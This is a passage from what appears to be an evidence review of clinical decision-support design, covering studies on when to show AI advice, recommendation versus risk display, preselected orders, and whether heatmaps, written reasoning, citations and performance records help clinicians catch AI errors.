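In medical imaging, a "concurrent reader" is software that shows its marks while the radiologist is reading, and a "second reader" is software that shows them afterward. A second reader should be less likely to cut a search short, because the radiologist examines the whole image before seeing the marks. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, human readers could see the software's marks as they read, and they found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed.

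*Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested software that detects lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Fifteen readers, including six who were not radiologists, examined 300 chest X-rays without AI and then immediately again with it. The average reader's sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, or about 16 more of the 147 X-rays with nodules. Specificity hardly changed (from 71.1% to 72.0%), so the readers found more nodules without raising more false alarms.

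This is good evidence that a second reader can help, but not that it is better than a concurrent one, because the study had no concurrent group. It also had no group that looked twice without AI. In daily use, radiologists might search less carefully the first time if they knew the software would check their work.

The experiment that AuntMinnieEurope described compared the two orders, and radiologists followed wrong AI advice almost as often when they saw it after making their own assessment as when they saw it first. Assessing the case before seeing AI advice may therefore protect against incomplete searches better than against persuasive but wrong advice.

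### Why the experiments disagree

The answer depends largely on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician. In Everett's trial, the model scored 12 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, so a physician who leaned toward its answer would usually gain. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can vary within one specialty. On 82 difficult endocrinology cases, the system's leading diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 23% for residents, 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist tested. Anchoring on this system would probably help a resident with the average case, but it could make the senior specialist less accurate. The resident would also be the least able to notice when the system was wrong.

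The steps an interface requires after the first answer probably matter too. Everett's physicians had to keep or revise each answer, and they saw the model's reasons and a critique of their own. The veterinary radiologists saw only flags and confidence levels, and could move on without reconsidering anything. In a study by Huang and colleagues, five junior specialists diagnosed cases again after reading the system's output and corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes. So doctors don't always ignore advice that follows their own assessment, but they may if it arrives as a bare number after a long checklist.

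In a written case, the clinician has all the facts from the start, so the timing of AI advice affects only how she interprets them. With a real patient, early advice can also affect which questions she asks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomized experiment in which physicians had AI assistance during the consultation. After adjustment, they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without AI. Advice during the consultation could prompt a physician to ask a useful question while the patient is still in the room, or steer her questions toward the wrong disease. Because the comparison group had no AI, the experiment can't show whether advice at the end would have worked as well.

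Some of the disagreement may be statistical noise. Fogliato and colleagues estimated, before analyzing their data, that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference three times as large as the one they found. Neither result is strong evidence against a moderate benefit from diagnosing first, like the one Yin and colleagues reported.

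### What the order costs in time

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own assessment. The researchers had expected seeing it afterward to be substantially slower. Times varied widely between individuals, so with only 19 radiologists, the study could have missed a real difference. Those who saw the advice afterward still felt slower. They averaged 2.5 out of 7 when rating whether the AI had made them faster, compared with 4.2 for those who saw it first.

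In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds with AI first and 688 with AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all from the AI-second group, which raised that group's average to 723 seconds. The 92-second difference was statistically significant, but excluding people from only one group makes the comparison less fair. For a doctor who used the system with 20 patients a day, an extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour.

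### Choosing an order

When a diagnosis matters and can wait a few minutes, the better default seems to be for clinicians to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice, provided that the AI produces its analysis independently. The main reason is the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Another is that recording clinicians' first answers lets a hospital calculate both rates of reliance and check whether clinicians' unaided skill is declining.

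Patients may also prefer that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing AI advice. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes vignette experiments in which people were wary of physicians who used AI for diagnosis, unless the physician made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice changed less than their reported trust.

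The clinician's first answer could be brief, such as a leading diagnosis and a level of confidence, and the interface could then show only the points on which the AI disagrees. This should take less time than completing a long form and reviewing it again. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried another approach, in which five clinicians wrote a note to a specialist and then gave it to a language model. They found that these clinicians engaged with the AI more deeply than seven others who had used it as they liked. Clinicians already know how to write such notes, so the extra step may feel less artificial. But a note that includes the clinician's suspected diagnosis could influence the model, so the software should analyze the patient's data before it receives the note.

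Showing the AI's advice first makes more sense when a delay could harm the patient, or when the AI has proved much more accurate than the people using it. It may also suit minor findings that a busy radiologist could overlook. Several of the veterinary radiologists said the software had helped them most with these. Fogliato and colleagues suggest limiting anchoring in this order by requiring a written reason or a second radiologist's opinion when someone disagrees with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. However, this would make rejecting the advice more work than accepting it.

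## Should the system recommend one action, offer options or only inform?

A system that estimates a patient's risk can show only that estimate, list several treatments or recommend one. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) calls a display that gives only the predicted risk "assistive" and one that gives a recommendation "directive". It describes a common expectation that assistive displays leave clinicians more room to combine the prediction with their own judgment, while directive displays have more effect on what clinicians do.

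An interface that only informs could plausibly preserve more of a doctor's judgment than one that recommends an action. A doctor can simply follow a recommendation, but has to work out what a number implies and may bring in facts the software doesn't have. Sivaraman and colleagues built a sepsis display that shows numbers instead of a recommendation. The physician selects a treatment plan, and the screen shows the estimated risk that the patient will later need a second-line drug and how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients. But a doctor can also ignore a number or be unsure what to do with it.

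Earlier reviews are inconclusive. Kawamoto's review found that systems did better when they recommended an action, but Van de Velde and colleagues found only one direct comparison, which showed almost no difference.

### A risk figure without advice

The University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands tried both formats with the same model. The model predicts a patient's chance of nausea or vomiting in the 24 hours after surgery, using seven characteristics such as age, sex, smoking and type of operation. Anesthesiologists can lower this risk with up to three preventive drugs or by giving the anesthetic through a vein instead of as a gas.

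In the first trial, researchers randomly assigned 79 anesthesiologists either to see each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. They treated about 12,000 patients in 2006 and 2007. The screen showed no recommendation for how many preventive treatments to give. Averages calculated from the trial's published percentages show what happened to the patients at lowest and highest risk.

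| Predicted risk | Preventive treatments per patient, usual care | Preventive treatments per patient, risk shown | Nausea or vomiting, usual care | Nausea or vomiting, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of patients | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| Highest tenth of patients | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The anesthesiologists who saw the figure matched treatment to risk more closely, but their patients did no better (odds ratio for nausea or vomiting 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10). The averages in the table show a much smaller overall increase in preventive treatment than the trial's rate ratio of 2.0 suggests. That ratio comes from a statistical model in which the effect varies with the patient's risk.

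Several things may explain why patients didn't benefit. Most high-risk patients still received no more than two preventive treatments, although some may have needed more. The model was only moderately accurate (AUROC 0.68). Anesthesiologists in the usual-care group were already giving more treatment to patients at higher risk, so the model's predictions added less information than its designers had hoped.

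Interviews suggest that the anesthesiologists also had trouble using the number. For *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight of them and surveyed all 57 included in the trial's analysis. Those who had seen the predicted risks said they used them but couldn't explain how. They usually decided about preventive drugs by intuition and considered nausea minor compared with more serious complications. The model didn't weigh the drugs' benefits against their harms, so the anesthesiologists had to do that themselves during the operation.

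The interviewees who had worked with the figure alone expected to usually follow a recommendation if the screen added one. Those who had never seen the figure thought a recommendation would add little. This contrast is weak evidence because it comes from only eight people, but it suggests that clinicians may not know which format they need until they have used one.

### The same risk with a recommendation

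The hospital then added a recommendation to the risk figure, based largely on international guidelines. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, compared 1,483 patients treated before or after the change. After it, anesthesiologists gave patients at greater risk an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.6). This time nausea and vomiting also became less common, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) in high-risk patients.

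The second study was not randomized, so it does not prove that the recommendation succeeded where the number had failed. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed over time. Of the 42 attending physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. The researchers still think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because both prescribing and nausea changed most in the patients at highest risk.

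The size of the benefit gives some reason to doubt that the extra drugs explain all of it. In planning the first trial, the researchers assumed that each drug lowers the risk by about a quarter. An average of half a drug more per patient should then lower it by about an eighth, for instance from 60% to 52%. The estimated odds ratio of 0.45 would mean a fall from 60% to 40%. The upper end of the confidence interval (0.72) corresponds to 52%, so the extra drugs could explain the whole effect only if it was much smaller than estimated. The first trial also increased treatment of the highest-risk tenth of patients by about half a drug each, but their nausea hardly changed.

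The recommendation was more forceful than the risk figure alone, but it also included a rule for turning a risk into a number of drugs. That extra knowledge may have helped anesthesiologists, and a table of suggested treatments beside the risk figure might have helped them as much.

When the software recommends an action, part of the decision is made outside the operating room. Somebody has to choose the risk at which it recommends another drug, and that choice depends on how they weigh nausea against side effects. Kappen and colleagues write that a hospital aiming to eliminate nausea must accept more liberal use of the drugs and set lower thresholds. If anesthesiologists follow the advice as readily as the interviewees expected, the people who set the threshold will have made that judgment for most patients. This may be acceptable for a common side effect with cheap treatments, but the hospital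 should recognize that the judgment has been made in advance. Neither study measured how often anesthesiologists were right to depart from the advice.

### Three kinds of advice in complex sepsis cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested the common expectation more directly by randomly assigning physicians to receive advice that was either more or less prescriptive. The AI system advised on how to treat patients who probably already had sepsis, unlike hospital alerts that try to detect it.

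Physicians had to choose a treatment plan for the next four hours. Twelve of the options combined a fluid choice (none, up to 1 liter, more than 1 liter, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with no, one or several vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case also had two to four conditional plans, such as starting a vasopressor only if fluid didn't work. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, and excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

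For each patient, the AI found the 100 most similar cases in a database, grouped them by treatment and ranked the treatments by death rate. This method can mislead if the patients aren't similar enough, because a treatment that doctors reserve for the sickest patients will look dangerous.

From the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that following the AI's top choice would have led to better results overall than the original doctors' decisions. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, including those where the plausible treatments differed greatly. The AI was therefore least reliable where doctors would most want help. The researchers deliberately chose six complex cases for the experiment.

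Researchers randomly assigned each of 228 critical care physicians to one of three displays: the treatment with the lowest estimated death rate, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A plan counted as optimal if a panel of sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, had given it the top rating. The researchers also estimated how often physicians would have chosen an optimal plan if they had always followed the advice.

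| Advice shown | Optimal plans chosen | Optimal plans if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made the best decisions with the most prescriptive display, which showed one recommendation. If less prescriptive advice protected judgment, one would expect the opposite. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). They also did better than those who saw options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance.

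None of the three displays differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) and a p-value of 0.077. The p-value is adjusted for multiple comparisons but the interval apparently isn't, which would explain why the interval excludes 1 even though the result isn't significant. The trial gives good evidence that one recommendation is better than a list of things to avoid, but only weak evidence that it is better than no advice.

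### How a poor recommendation could help

Physicians who saw the single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, but they didn't simply ignore it. The researchers propose that many of them used "advice adaptation", reconsidering the case and moving toward the recommended plan without fully accepting it.

In an invented example, a physician first plans to give one vasopressor and no fluid, while the AI recommends up to 1 liter of fluid and no vasopressor. The best plan is to give both.

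| | No fluid | Up to 1 liter | More than 1 liter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Adjacent | AI's recommendation | Adjacent |
| **One vasopressor** | Physician's first plan | Adjacent, and the best plan | |

The recommendation makes her think again about fluid, so she adds it but keeps the vasopressor. Her first plan and the AI's were both wrong, but her final plan is right. A hospital log would record this as an override. The two rates of reliance would not capture the improvement either, since they cover only cases where the clinician or the software was right at the start.

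The trial's results fit this account fairly well. Physicians chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% without advice. The increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some automation bias. But physicians were more selective about adjacent plans, one step away on the grid. The share choosing an adjacent plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was highly significant.

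When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a plan adjacent to the AI's recommendation had much higher odds of choosing an optimal one than those who chose something further away (adjusted odds ratio 48.4, 95% confidence interval 13.6 to 172.6). This suggests that the best plan was often one step from the AI's poor recommendation, so physicians could improve their decisions by moving partway toward the AI. If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, the same habit would have led them away from it. Six cases are too few to show how often an AI's errors in practice would be this close to the best plan.

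The researchers also didn't see anyone change a plan. Physicians saw the advice before giving any answer, so the evidence for adaptation comes from comparing choices made with and without AI. Participants' comments give adaptation a little support. Seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One wrote that it "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

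Physicians seem to have focused on the AI instead of the patient when the displays were less prescriptive. When shown options to consider, they chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and they weren't noticeably better at telling good lists from poor ones. Some found it frustrating to see opposing treatments with similar confidence. Showing options to avoid had little effect unless the list wrongly included a good treatment, in which case physicians chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. In the comments, 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

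The participants were mostly academic physicians in the United States, and the experts' ratings can't show which patients would have survived. Still, the results suggest that a single recommendation can leave room for judgment if physicians can easily change part of it. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would make that harder. The researchers suggest showing the recommendation first, offering further options on request, and marking complex cases so that physicians know when the advice is less reliable.

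### When more options changed more decisions

A trial with 402 US primary care physicians seems to support offering options. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reported that physicians switched from an existing plan in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

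Each physician decided on two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for three more days of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory painkiller (NSAID) instead. The share choosing an NSAID rose from 30.5% when one was listed to 56.4% when two, three or four were. In the other, the existing plan was to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon, and the alternative was to try a new NSAID as well. The increase was smaller in this case, from 57.5% to 67.8%.

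The new trial repeated the arthritis case from a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, with updated details, and found the opposite result. In the 1995 experiment, adding a second alternative reduced the share of physicians choosing any alternative from 47% to 28%. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that extra options make a decision harder, so people stay with the current plan. Collins, who co-authored the new trial, notes in *More options, more action* that the 1995 paper has 622 citations.

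A longer list could attract more choices just by chance. Someone picking at random would choose an NSAID half the time if the list had one, and 80% of the time if it had four. But in the back-pain case, the share was 55.2% with two NSAIDs, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four, so random picking can't be the main explanation. Altinger and colleagues suggest that several similar drugs may act as an implicit recommendation for that type of drug. Physicians who disliked one NSAID may also have found another they preferred. (The two groups were less alike than randomization would usually make them, since 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the others. Whether this affected the results is unclear.)

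The sepsis and painkiller trials are compatible because they measured different things. In both, physicians chose listed treatments more often when they saw a list. The painkiller lists contained only appropriate drugs with similar risks and benefits, so physicians couldn't make a bad choice. The sepsis lists often contained poor, conflicting plans, so choosing from the list didn't improve decisions. Several NSAIDs are effectively one recommendation with a choice of product, but a physician shown both "give fluid" and "remove fluid" still has to work out which is right.

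Altinger and colleagues go too far in suggesting that multiple alternatives may improve clinical decisions. They designed the cases so that keeping the existing plan was also reasonable, and they told physicians there was no single right answer. The trial therefore shows how to change decisions, but not whether the new decisions were better. To test that, researchers would need to include inappropriate options and count how often physicians rejected them.

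### When the order is already selected

A preselected order goes further than a recommendation, because the clinician has to act to remove it. In the trial behind *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure had several boxes already checked. It fired 1,243 times, each time proposing a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist, plus either starting a blood-pressure drug (813 times) or adjusting the dose of one (430 times).

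Clinicians overrode or deferred about three-quarters of the alerts, despite the checked boxes. When they did place an order from an alert, they still had to sign it. They signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, but only 12.0% of those to adjust its dose. For a similar class of drugs, the figures were 38.8% and 14%. The researchers think clinicians were hesitant to commit to immediate action inside an alert. Clinicians may have wanted to repeat the blood-pressure reading or talk to the patient first. These figures don't include an alert with empty boxes for comparison, so they can't show how much the preselection mattered.

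The default in Rochester's COVID test panel seems to have been much more powerful than the one in the kidney alert, because clinicians who signed the test also signed the precautions. The kidney alert interrupted clinicians with a new decision and gave them a second chance to drop the order. A default's strength therefore probably depends on how many steps remain before the order takes effect, as well as on whether the box is already checked.

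A preselected order supports a clinician's decision if the clinician still notices when the order is wrong. Suppose the order is right for 80 of 100 patients. At one hospital, clinicians keep it for 76 of those 80 and remove it for 15 of the other 20. At another, they keep it for 79 of the 80 but remove it for only 2 of the 20. The second hospital has the higher acceptance rate (97%, compared with 81%), but there the software is effectively making the decision. Because the acceptance rate alone would favor the second hospital, a hospital has to review the patients for whom the order was wrong to find out whether clinicians are still deciding.

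Preselection is easiest to justify when an unnecessary order would do little harm and missing a necessary one could do a lot. The kidney alert treated its orders alike, although an unneeded blood test harms the patient much less than the wrong dose of a drug. A hospital could preselect the test but let the clinician choose the drug and dose, and display the recommended treatment beside the empty box.

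## Do explanations and performance figures help clinicians judge advice?

A clinician can sensibly adapt or reject a recommendation only if she has some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose software labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia". Case-level information about this X-ray, such as a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the result, would let her check whether the software reacted to a shadow in the lung or to something irrelevant, such as a pacemaker wire. To learn how often the software makes mistakes, she would need population-level information about its record, but she couldn't use that to determine whether this label is one of the mistakes.

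### What makes an explanation informative

An explanation helps a clinician judge advice only if it tends to look less convincing when the advice is wrong. In a hypothetical example, software gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases and offers one of two kinds of explanation.

| Invented example | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Looks convincing when the advice is right | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
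| Looks convincing when the advice is wrong | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Chance the advice is right if the explanation looks convincing | 88% | 80% |
| Chance the advice is right if it looks unconvincing | 29% | 80% |

If explanation A is unconvincing, clinicians have a good reason to reject the advice. With explanation B, the advice has an 80% chance of being right whether or not the explanation is convincing, so the explanation adds no information. It could still make clinicians more willing to accept everything the software recommends, which would raise their accuracy if the software was better than they were. A trial that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't distinguish A from B.

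### Boxes and typical examples

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, most of them still in training, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either "local" or "global" explanations. A local explanation put boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

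"Global" here means that the explanations described how the tool works in general, by comparing X-rays with typical examples. They contained no error rates.

| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanation (boxes) | Global explanation (typical example) |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped physicians when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians with boxes did slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance, especially since each physician saw only two such cases. Physicians with boxes were also more likely to agree with the advice after little deliberation, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes therefore seem closer to explanation B, since they increased acceptance without helping physicians catch errors.

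The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so a hospital that only surveyed its staff would probably have missed the difference. But radiologists on the research team wrote the explanations to imitate a high-performing system, and real software might produce less persuasive explanations when it is wrong. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than a diagnosis alone.

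### Can a heatmap expose a biased model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model, such as one that diagnoses a disease too often in a particular group of patients. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which could involve pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

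In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. When the predictions were biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. This is good evidence against treating such explanations as a safeguard, because the trial assigned them at random and included realistic errors in the advice.

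One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there, as *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues) points out. Fluid from heart failure and infection from pneumonia can both cloud the lungs. If a model mistakes one for the other, the heatmap may still highlight the right area, and the doctor will see nothing wrong. The paper also cites evidence that many heatmap methods produce explanations that don't depend on the underlying model, so those heatmaps can't reveal the model's mistakes.

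### A study in which heatmaps seemed to help

The result was much more encouraging in the mammography experiment that AuntMinnieEurope described, where radiologists followed deliberately wrong ratings about half as often with heatmaps as without them. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the rating before making their own assessment, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it afterward. The least experienced radiologists improved the most.

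However, the design doesn't separate the effect of the heatmap from practice or order. Six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps. By the third reading, they had seen every image twice. They had also read the full set once with AI ratings, which the researchers had altered in 30% of cases, so they may have learned to be more skeptical. To rule this out, the study would have needed a group that read the images a third time with ratings alone.

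The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped the radiologists notice them. They moved the AI's rating up or down by one category on a standard scale of suspicion. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they could have contradicted the altered ratings. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the rating come from the same faulty analysis, so they may not conflict.

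The effects were also smaller after adjustment. The adjusted odds ratio for following wrong ratings shown first was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%.

### Small average gains that vary between clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions, and finally with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the predictions, but was only 88.5% with the heatmap, which was not a significant further gain. Practice should have favored the heatmap because it came last, which makes the lack of a clear benefit more informative.

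More specialized explanations may work better. A team working on melanoma argued that most methods can't produce precisely located explanations in terms that clinicians use, and built a system to do so. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), these explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. This supports using explanations, although the dermatologists could have become more accurate by accepting more correct advice rather than by catching more errors.

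Individual clinicians can also differ widely from the average. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. A model gave its own estimates and explained each one by showing similar parts of images from its training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks. The average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it only to 14.3 days, and this further drop could be due to chance.

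Some participants became less accurate with explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants' age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who later said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, so clinicians may sometimes know whether an explanation is useful to them. But this evidence is weak, because there were only 10 participants and they don't normally estimate age by eye. Average confidence rose significantly when explanations were added, but accuracy did not.

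### Reasons written by a language model

A written reason seems easier to check than a heatmap, because it makes claims that a doctor can compare with the case, but it can also be persuasive when it is wrong. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues studied this with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, participants saw similar images, a heatmap, a plain-language explanation from a language model, or only a prediction with a confidence level.

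Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university, reports that written explanations produced the largest improvement in laypeople's accuracy when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest decline when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

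That account gives no figures for physicians, so it is hard to tell how well they resisted. They also deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own judgment, especially if the advice came with a written explanation. This supports having clinicians assess the case first. It is also a reason not to rely on medical training alone to protect against wrong advice, particularly since the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment were wrong in about three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong.

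In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three types of written output from GPT-4. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a "chain-of-thought" explanation).

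| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

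(The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation. Radiologists also followed 94.0% of right diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, we would expect flaws to make them more hesitant, although the cases in the two groups weren't the same.

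The advice also differed between the groups, because asking GPT-4 for a different format changed its diagnoses. For a woman whose eye melanoma had spread, the step-by-step version correctly named melanoma, while the list of five didn't include it. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning must therefore come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little or no explanation. However, limiting the analysis to those cases excluded many where the format could have mattered most.

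The poor results for the list may have a separate cause. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and so discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers would need to give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

A clinician can check a citation more directly than a heatmap, by reading the source. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

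When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. CORA's citations therefore resemble explanation A, but these percentages imply that nearly half of its wrong answers (11 of 24) appeared to have support, as did 143 of 168 right ones.

Physicians' own judgments of the citations were closely related to whether they changed their minds.

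| Initial disagreement | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The researchers did not randomize the citations. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely both to judge its citations supportive and to switch. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was correct, but that may be hard to do. The table therefore doesn't show that adding a citation causes physicians to abandon correct answers. The lower row also covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise.

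Physicians had good reason to trust a citation that seemed supportive. In disagreements where a citation seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%). But a signal that is usually reliable makes the remaining errors harder to catch, as with an unmarked mammogram. Caution also led physicians to miss correct advice when no citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but physicians accepted only 17 of its corrections.

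Clinicians in a busy hospital might use citations less carefully than the physicians in the experiment, who had to rate every passage and saw the relevant sentences highlighted by software. Without these steps, a doctor may notice only that a source exists. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even random citations increased non-experts' trust in an answer. They suggest that interfaces show whether a source establishes the answer or merely concerns the same disease or drug. To test the effect of citations properly, they propose showing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and also without citations.

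### Showing radiologists the record

A performance record compares past advice with what patients turned out to have, so it could warn clinicians about errors that look convincing. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eight radiologists such a record for prostate cancer. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 MRI scans alone, then saw the AI's prediction and finalized their answer. At least 30 days later, each received a page of results from that round showing their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with and without AI, the same figures for the AI alone, and how many of their changed answers had been right or wrong. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing.

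In the second round, they diagnosed 100 scans and saw the AI's prediction from the start. Fifty of these scans had also been in the first round, which allows a direct comparison.

| 50 shared scans | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| First round, after seeing the AI's prediction | 65.7% | 85.9% | 56.2% |
| Second round, with performance figures and AI first | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
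| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | 58.8% |

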